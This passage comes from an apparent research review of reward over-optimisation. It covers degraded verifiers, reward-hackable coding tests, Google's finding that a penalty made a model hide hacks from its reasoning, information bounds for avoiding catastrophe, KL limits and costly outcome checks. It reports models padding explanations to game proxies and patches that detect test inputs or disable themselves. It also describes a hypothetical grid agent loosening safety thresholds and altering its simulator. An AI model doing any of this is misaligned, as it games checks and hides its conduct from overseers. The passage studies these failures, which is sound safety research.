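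The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of language models, GPT-3, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident nonsense, optimisation will produce more of it and both scores will rise, so the experiments may understate over-optimisation. But the gold model may become unreliable on strange outputs, so some of the measured fall in its score could come from its own errors.

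The labels were also more consistent than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, whereas people often disagree about which answer is better.

### An exact oracle

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task small and regular enough for a program to compute the true reward, so it needs no learned gold model. A gate, an ordered list of rules, decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as sending an email. A language model then has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. The rules depend on ten features of the request, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features can combine into 124,416 different cases.

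Suppose a gate's only rule is to block messages that contain passwords and go to a public address. It blocks an intern's email because of two features, the passwords and the address. With those two fixed, no change to the other eight features, including the sender's role, alters the decision, so the pair is sufficient. Neither feature is sufficient alone, so the pair is a minimal sufficient reason. A program can find every such reason for a case by checking each of the 1,024 possible sets of features against every value of the features outside the set.

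The true reward combines precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall *R* is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, measured on the reason it covers best. The reward is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. An explanation of the blocked email that cites the passwords, the address, the intern's role and the tool has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its reward is 0.67.

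Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven degraded verifiers, each of which gets one part of this calculation wrong:

- The sufficiency proxy scores how nearly the cited features settle the decision, and ignores superfluous ones.
- The recall-only proxy drops precision from the formula.
- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision, and ignores the reasons.
- The noisy verifier misreads each feature, as cited or not cited, with a fixed probability.
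- The coarse verifier can't tell similar features apart.
- The stale verifier works from a copy of the gate with one rule missing.
- The LLM judge uses a language model to read off which features an explanation cites, a job that a fixed program does in the exact version.

### Testing a verifier before training

A verifier can give very inaccurate scores and still rank two explanations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure selection error, the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ. A tie counts as half an error, so a verifier that gave every explanation the same score would have a selection error of 0.5. For the test, which requires no training run, they wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 cases, including a faithful one, one that cites only half the reason and one that cites every feature.

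They also record whether a verifier is optimistic, meaning its scores are too high on average, or pessimistic, meaning they are too low.

The training runs started from a language model with 4 billion parameters that scored 0.731 on gates it had never seen, and each run lasted 150 steps. The table gives the selection error and average error of each verifier on training cases, and the true reward on unseen gates after training. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

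| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average error in score | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only proxy | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
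| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

When trained on the exact reward, the model improved to 0.871 on average. When trained on the sufficiency proxy, its true reward in the first run fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while its proxy score ended at 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from the last step of training cites eight features, of which three matter. Its precision is 0.375 and its recall is 1, so its true reward is 0.55, but its proxy score is perfect. The number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got shorter over the same period, so counting words would not have revealed the padding.

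The outcome-only verifier failed in a different way. At each step the model wrote eight explanations of the same case, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight got the same score and the model learned nothing. The score was perfect almost from the start, while the true reward ended below its starting point by less than the margin of error.

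The LLM judge did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit it, because at the start of training it gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731. The selection error implied that the model would not, since the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the final result of 0.865 was level with that from the exact reward. However, this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify the features an explanation cited, while the program worked out which of them mattered. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that have to decide for themselves whether a piece of work is good.

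### Why overrated outputs are exploited

Training compares outputs with each other, so an error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm. Damage comes from errors that raise some scores more than others, and it depends on which outputs those errors favour.

Best-of-n selects for drafts that the scoring model overrates, such as the letters with invented court rulings, and against drafts that the model underrates. If underrating is rare, it does the advice service little harm, because the service only occasionally misses the best letter of a batch and sends the second best.

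Reinforcement learning makes this worse. An overrated habit earns more reward, becomes more common and then earns more again. The sufficiency proxy never lowers the score for citing an extra feature and often raises it, so a model can easily drift towards citing more. An underrated habit becomes rarer, so errors in scoring it occur less often. The model then loses the chance to learn something good, but it isn't pushed towards any particular kind of bad output.

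Arunkumar and colleagues defined damage as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. They modelled it as a constant times the selection error times the share of steps in which the model learned anything. The fitted constant was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the measured 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier it gives 0.07, less than half of the measured 0.158. They fitted the formula after the runs, so these figures are not predictions.

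Pessimistic errors can make the model worse, not just slow its learning. With the 5% noisy verifier the model still improved, to 0.821, but with 15% and 30% noise it ended below its starting point, about as low as with the sufficiency proxy. At 15% noise, the verifier misreads at least one of the ten features in 80% of explanations. With an earlier version of the training method, which did not limit the size of each update, the model fell to 0.083 under the same noise.

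At a given selection error, noise did less damage than optimism and was easier to detect. At 30% noise, the verifier's own score ended at 0.456, well below the true 0.641, so a designer who saw it would know that something was wrong. The sufficiency proxy's score was 0.940, which would give no such warning. For this reason, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend leaning towards pessimism when a designer has to choose.

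### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the study with different software, a second model and several training set-ups. The sufficiency proxy lowered the true reward relative to exact training in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The model cited more features each time. But the true reward fell by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In their tests, the difference was not explained by the size of the trainable part of the model, its numerical precision or the amount of training.

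The constants in the damage formula also changed, to 0.565 and 0.175. For the same selection error, optimistic verifiers still did more damage, 3.2 times as much compared with 2.3 times before, but the 95% interval for the new ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5. The study is good evidence about which kinds of verifier are dangerous, but its estimates of how much harm to expect are unreliable.

No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. When Arunkumar and colleagues prepared the second model better before training, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the sufficiency proxy rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. This result suggests that a model may need some competence to find the flaw, so larger models could be more prone to exploit one.

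The oracle computes its formula exactly, but the formula does not quite measure what people want. On five real access policies that the models had not seen in training, the model trained on the sufficiency proxy cited nearly everything. It still got the highest average score of six models, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error and its precision was among the lowest. Someone who wanted to know why a request had failed would probably have preferred one of the other models.

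Selection error is also harder to measure without an oracle. To run the same test with six drafts for each of 60 letters, the advice service would need the lawyer to judge 360 drafts. That would take her 120 hours, much less than labelling the comparisons to train a scoring model. But the service would also have to include the right kinds of bad draft. Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations that cite every feature in their test, which let them see that the sufficiency proxy overrated them. If nobody thinks to include drafts with a particular flaw, the selection error won't reflect it.

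### An accidental penalty at Google

Developers of frontier models have no such oracle, but an accident can reveal something similar. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

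Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the course of the run, features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

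In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the original run, though it comes from one small run, and the features of the solutions are an imperfect measure of hacking. Checking on a model by reading its reasoning takes little effort, and the penalty made that check less informative. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

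### Coding tests that accept wrong patches

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it can accept a program that fails on others. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the verifiers for mathematics and code as exact, which is fair for a proof checker but not for a test suite. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening test suites, gives an example from Django, a web framework. The correct fix converts a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

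Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how common this is. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI system writes a patch for a real problem in an open-source project and passes if the project's tests pass. For 49 of its tasks, Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the developers' own fix on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

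With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. One patch switched itself off when the test functions called it. The share of vulnerable tasks therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a test suite that seems sound now may be vulnerable to later models.

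A fix that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong, since a problem can have several good solutions. With the stronger attacker, only 21.8% of tasks showed the difference on an input that the problem description mentions.

These patches came from a model that had been told to cheat. To see what happens without that instruction, Rajan examined examples that other researchers had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each example because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Of the 873 patches Rajan could run, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case in the problem description. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong fixes. Most of the rest differed harmlessly, such as in formatting. In other reviews by language models, the figure ranged from 6.4% to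 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts. In a second public set of training data, the share was 5.4%.

Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate exploitation. One detected the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login service. Rajan did not test whether training on such examples makes a model worse, but each one rewarded the model for getting past the tests.

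Other benchmarks did better. On DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, and a review by a language model found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed. On a set of 61 scientific tasks, the attacks never succeeded. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an audit by OpenAI in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that did so. The same test suite can wrongly accept one patch and wrongly reject another, errors that Arunkumar and colleagues call optimistic and pessimistic.

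Maintainers may reject a patch even if it behaves correctly. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches. They said whether they would accept each patch and, if not, why. As the title indicates, they would have rejected many that passed the automated tests. The reasons they could give included breaking other code and poor quality, which the tests for a single problem may not cover.

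Language models can write stronger tests, but those tests also need checking. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a model wrote failed on the correct fix, so they would have penalised correct solutions. After Rajan discarded these, a language model judged whether the remaining tests blocked the cheating patches. In 42 of the cases where it judged that they did, running the code could verify the judgement, and 16 of those judgements were wrong. Running the code gives a reliable answer, but only where a correct fix already exists for comparison.

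Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, an average of 33 minutes for each task in the benchmark. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 still accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one.

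## How much human judgement a proxy needs before it is optimised hard

A designer who lacks the resources to check every output can still collect a fixed number of human judgements before optimising the proxy. That number limits how far the proxy is worth optimising. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, but had no formula for how much optimisation a given number of comparisons supports.

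### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model of selection. The model has a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response eligible with probability *p*. For the advice service, the stock might be every letter the assistant could write to any tenant, and the eligible responses would be the letters that answer the tenant at hand. The designer picks *M* pairs of responses without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come, and somebody reports which response in each pair is better. The system then uses these reports to choose one of the eligible responses.

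Without any comparisons, the system chooses blindly and gets μ on average. Its gain is the expected true reward of its choice minus μ. Whatever reward model the designer fits to the comparisons,

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence, in nats, of the system's choices from blind ones, and log is the natural logarithm. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the ceiling.

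*K* limits the gain because a system can only do better than blind choice by choosing differently. The rewards of blind choices are normally distributed, and raising the mean of a normal distribution by *x* standard deviations takes a divergence of at least *x*²/2 nats. A system that may diverge by 2 nats can therefore gain at most 2σ, and one that may diverge by 8 nats can gain at most 4σ.

The limit from *M* holds because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses. The system learns nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. About 2*pM* of the compared responses are eligible. Even if the system knew their rewards exactly, it could only choose the best of them. The best of *N* normal draws is on average at most √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

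The table gives the ceiling for *p* = 0.01, the divergence at which the two limits are equal, and roughly how many candidates best-of-n needs to reach that divergence.

| Comparisons | Eligible responses compared | Ceiling on the gain | Divergence where the limits meet | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.26σ | 5.3 nats | 550 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 nats | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 nats | 54,000 |

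A hundred times as much human judgement raises the ceiling by 37%. At forty minutes per comparison, the housing lawyer would need a little over three working years to make the comparisons in the first row and more than three hundred to make those in the last.

The ceiling is also loose. The best of 20,000 normal draws averages only about 4.0σ above the mean, and a million comparisons are far too few to identify it. To show what designers can achieve, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2*M*) responses and rank them by comparing every pair. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 responses. About 14 of these will be eligible for a given prompt, and the best of 14 averages about 1.7σ above the mean. The ceiling is 2.6 times as high, though this ratio falls towards √2 as *M* grows with *p* fixed.

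### Matching optimisation to the number of comparisons

The formula suggests that *K* should grow like log(*pM*). Slower growth leaves some of what the system could have learned from the comparisons unused, and faster growth doesn't raise the ceiling. Because the divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, this means increasing candidates in proportion to comparisons. A service that doubles its comparisons, for example, can double the number of drafts per letter. The term *p* represents how far judgements about one prompt help with another. Nobody knows its value for a real service, so the formula doesn't fix the exact number of drafts.

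Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger *K* risks over-optimisation, but their bound doesn't imply that the true reward will fall. In the proofs that the gain is achievable, the proxy reward of a response is the best estimate of its true reward given the comparisons. A system that maximises this estimate does at least as well on average as one that chooses without using it. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must systematically overrate some responses, as real reward models do.

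The experiment used the 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest gold score at any *n*. If the theory is right, this peak should rise linearly with √(log *M*).

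For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √*M* and 57.1% for a line in *M*. This is strong evidence that the returns to extra comparisons diminish steeply. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a line in log *M* explained 99.0%. When random noise changed about a third of the gold model's labels, log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log *M*). With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better.

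The starting height and slope were fitted separately for each line, so the fits test the shape of the curve and not the height of the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the gold score, which the advice service doesn't have. They did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, but they got similar results by reweighting existing answers to imitate it. Tests with human judges remain to be done.

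### Objectives fixed in advance

In this model, a service with too few judgements misses an improvement. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the result can be much worse when a very capable agent acts in the world. They study objectives that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

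One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This increases both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

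True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* set between two values. The higher one, the contemporary value, is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without information about the environment or people's preferences. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change to the grid's software accepted, so this value is close to what the grid already provides. The lower one, the primordial value, is the best that people can expect when a perfect optimiser maximises a reward function unrelated to what they want. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero and far below the contemporary value, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

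Their main theorem concerns a perfect optimiser of a fixed proxy. To keep its performance at *V* or above, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. The attainability *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome.

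With a threshold of 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, the part in square brackets is 2.33 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.33 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.33 million comparisons, or nearly 800 years of the lawyer's working time.

A toy case in the paper shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose there are a million equally likely environments, each with a different list of outcomes the agent can reach. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which environment the agent will face, and the agent then picks the outcome on its list with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contains no information about safety, that outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per list, and what the designer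 specifies for one list doesn't help with another. The designer therefore has to plan for each of the million lists in advance. In the toy case, policies chosen blindly are safe more often, say 60% of the time, so people would be better off with an agent that did not optimise at all.

The total of 2.33 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying just one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits per outcome grows only with the logarithm of 1/*b*. Lowering *b* from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number from 2.33 to 8.97 bits. For one outcome to need a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, *b* would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. A value that small is conceivable if nearly all the outcomes are meaningless noise,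 but then the estimate depends heavily on how one counts possible outcomes.

### The premises of the catastrophe result

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that judging one outcome reveals nothing about any other. If that were true, reward models would be useless. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same true reward. The attainability *a* then becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in the group. They add that this may not change the bound. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

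That is the most favourable case for their argument. Suppose instead that each group has a thousand outcomes, and that each outcome independently has a one in a million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach a given group about one time in a thousand, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330. With a million outcomes per group, it falls below 4 bits. How much judgement a designer needs therefore depends mostly on how far each judgement generalises, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work to treat more fully.

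The theorem also assumes that what an agent can bring about is unrelated to what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same authors, gives a reason to doubt this: people have spent a long time shaping the world to their liking, so its present state contains information about their preferences.

The later paper also replaces the definition of catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues call their earlier approach problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is not obvious. The new scale runs from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent down to the value of a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In Minecraft, the lower end might be a world of randomly chosen blocks in place of the city a player has spent years building. Performance is catastrophic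 to degree 0.5 if it has fallen at least halfway down this scale. In a small grid world where the two values are 7.8 and 0, that means 3.9 or less. The new definition doesn't come with a new bound on how much information the proxy needs.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. They agree that this is not the best approach, since an agent could receive feedback while it acts, or ask about outcomes it is unsure of. In the toy case, this would take far less human judgement, because only one of the million lists matters once the agent knows which environment it is in. A person who checked the agent's proposals one by one before it acted would find a safe outcome after a hundred checks on average. The agent would have to wait for each check, and the person would have to judge correctly. Marklund and colleagues leave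 open when continual updating would avert catastrophe.

The agent in the theorem is also a perfect optimiser, which knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For a weaker agent, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply about people's preferences, some proxy containing no more than that lets the agent beat the contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure. The agent starts from the best blind policies and uses what little it knows to favour some over others. This works unless those policies are all certain to be equally good in the real environment. An agent of limited capability can therefore do better than either a perfect optimiser or one that doesn't optimise. Goldilocks' Law doesn't give the size of the gain or a way for a designer to find the right pressure.

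Current systems are far from perfect optimisers, and developers often stop training early and deploy the system without further changes. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything once it is in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it were maximising something.

### Why one model gives a plateau and the other a disaster

The two models differ in what happens when an agent optimises hard for a proxy that contains no information. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the agent gets μ, the same as if it chose blindly, because it picks an arbitrary response from the stock and such responses are ordinary. The gain therefore levels off once the agent optimises more than the comparisons support.

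Marklund and colleagues distinguish arbitrary outcomes from ordinary ones, because a capable agent can reach states that nobody would reach by accident, and most of them are bad for people. In the toy case, an agent that chooses its policy blindly is safe 60% of the time, and one that optimises an uninformative proxy is safe 1% of the time. Optimising harder than the proxy supports therefore destroys value that people already had.

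Which model fits better depends on what the system can do. The advice service chooses among letters that its assistant might have written anyway, so it is closer to the plateau. An agent that can change both a grid's safety thresholds and the simulator that tests them is closer to the disaster. The service's letters can still get worse if its scoring model gives higher scores to those that cite invented court rulings.

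### What a limit on KL divergence can do

Both papers recommend limiting optimisation, which is usually done by capping or penalising KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* gives the rationale.

That 2026 paper explains that a reward model learns from the starting system's outputs, so keeping the trained system close to those outputs keeps the proxy accurate but limits how much the system can learn. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error on test data guarantees a small loss of true reward even in the worst case. But no fixed level of error is low enough in general, mainly because optimisation moves the system away from the data the designer used to measure the error.

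*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a limit on divergence restricts how much the system changes, but not in which direction. Training the assistant to open more of its drafts with an empty compliment can produce the same divergence as training it to open them with a plain-English summary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the divergence penalty as a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a proxy can do but does not repair the proxy.

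Experiments have found little benefit from a KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, both without the penalty and with four different penalty weights. A stronger gold judge found similar reward hacking in every case. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier findings. Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

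A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also make results worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made a model cheat less than it had at the start. A strong penalty removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it pulled the model back towards its original mixture of honest and cheating answers. Such a penalty helps only if the starting model behaves better than the one training would otherwise produce.

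### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stopping rule that takes direction into account. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies together form a solid shape with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each rise fastest in one direction, and the angle θ between these directions measures how much they disagree.

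Optimisation starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the assistant has ten lines in a letter for citing statutes and giving practical advice. The proxy gives 2 points for each line of statutes and 1 for each line of advice, but their true values are 1 and 2. The assistant starts with two lines of each. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two lines of statutes for every line of advice, until the letter is full. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing advice with statutes.

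| Stage | Lines of statutes | Lines of advice | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Letter is full | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The designer doesn't know the true reward but may be able to put an upper limit on θ. The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest rate. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest rate. The true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the path. If that sum exceeds 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, the true reward could be falling. In the example, θ is about 37° and sin θ is 0.6. Once the letter is full, the proxy rises at only 32% of its fastest rate, so the assistant stops there, at the highest true reward on its path.

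The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within the limit could fall. If the proxy had been exactly right but the designer had allowed for an error of 37°, the assistant would have stopped at 16 points when it could have reached 20.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with 30,400 data points. Without the early-stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions, so this figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

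Designers need human judgement to set an upper limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. But a designer who can show that θ is smaller can safely optimise further. In the letter example, evidence that θ was below 18° would let the assistant continue to the proxy's maximum, because no true reward that close to the proxy would fall along the way. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could use the same test to detect when it needs more information about the true reward, but they explored this only briefly.

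## What a price on checking outcomes does

If checking the true reward of an action reduces an agent's score, the agent has to decide which outcomes are worth checking. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) formalises this problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward for it. It tries to maximise its total reward minus a fixed amount *c* for each check.

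Rewards count towards the return even when the agent doesn't see them. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) define the return as the sum of *R* − *ic* over all steps, where *R* is the reward, *i* is 1 if the agent observes the reward and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the amount subtracted for each observation. A letter with the wrong deadline harms the tenant, so it lowers the return even if nobody discovers the mistake. The agent can check only after it acts, so checking can only improve later decisions.

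Schulze and Evans give the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the two treatments have almost the same average results. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but the standard theory of learning by trial and error cannot identify that point because it has no term for the cost of evaluating an outcome.

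### When to check and when to stop

The agent should check an outcome when the value of the information is greater than *c*. That value depends on how many decisions remain, since the agent can use what it learns in all of them.

Krueger and colleagues begin with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options with unknown average rewards. The best policy checks for a number of steps and then stops for good. After a step without a check, the agent has learned nothing new and has fewer steps left in which to use new information, so a check that wasn't worth its price at the previous step still isn't.

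An agent that considers only one check at a time will stop too early, because a single observation rarely changes which option looks best. Suppose the advice service has an old template for repair requests that works 60% of the time. A new one is equally likely to work 70% or 30% of the time, so its expected success rate is 50%. To check a letter, somebody phones the tenant a month later. One success raises the new template's expected rate to 58%, which is still below 60%, so a single check appears to be worth nothing. Two successes raise it to 64%. If the service switches templates after two successes and then sends 1,000 letters, it gains 11 repairs on average, before subtracting the cost of the checks. With enough checks to establish the new template's true success rate, it would gain up to 50.

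Krueger and colleagues measure regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option, plus the total penalty for its checks. Over *n* steps, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to *n*^(2/3), compared with *n*^(1/2) for an agent that sees every reward without penalty.

The difference comes from options that are almost equally good. If two average rewards differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. An agent that sees rewards for free loses at most Δ per observation, or about 1/Δ in total. An agent that pays *c* per check loses about *c*/Δ² in total, because the charge stays the same however small Δ is. Either agent could instead skip the comparison and risk losing *n*Δ over *n* steps. Regret is greatest when the two losses are equal, so it grows as √*n* with free observations and *n*^(2/3) with paid ones. Over a million steps, that is 1,000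 and 10,000 respectively, leaving out constants. The average loss per step still shrinks towards zero, so a price slows learning but doesn't prevent it, provided that the agent starts checking.

### Agents that check too little or too much

Many standard learning methods would never start checking outcomes. Some assume the best plausible rewards, and others pick one plausible set of rewards at random. Both then plan as if those rewards were correct, so they have no reason to pay for a check. Schulze and Evans add that methods which learn the value of each action from experience also fail, because an action with a check always earns *c* less than the same action without one.

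Schulze and Evans tested a planner called BAMCP, which simulates possible futures before each decision. It chose between two options that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, over up to 40 trials, and each check subtracted 0.5 from its score. BAMCP scored closer to random choice than to the best policy because it seldom checked. Its simulated agents mostly ignored the results of checks, so checks appeared worthless. Schulze and Evans then built BAMCP++, in which the simulated agents learn from checks. With more than 15 trials, it scored nearly as well as an agent that knew the better option but had the penalty for three checks deducted.

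BAMCP++ also did best on 25 random problems with five states and three actions. It scored 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a rule that checks each action the first few times and then stops. But on the largest problem, with 10 states and 50 episodes, the simple rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9. BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations as before but far more possible futures to explore.

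An agent also has to decide where to check. In one environment that Krueger and colleagues built, the agent walks down a long corridor that forks at the end. It can't avoid the corridor, so only the rewards beyond the fork are worth knowing. Methods that estimated the value of information for each state did better here because they didn't check rewards in the corridor. In a second environment, a simple chain of states, these methods earned higher rewards than the other methods but checked so often that their net value, after subtracting the cost of checking, was lower. When checks were expensive, an agent that never checked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn that these small experiments are not a rigorous test of the methods.

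### When nobody is watching

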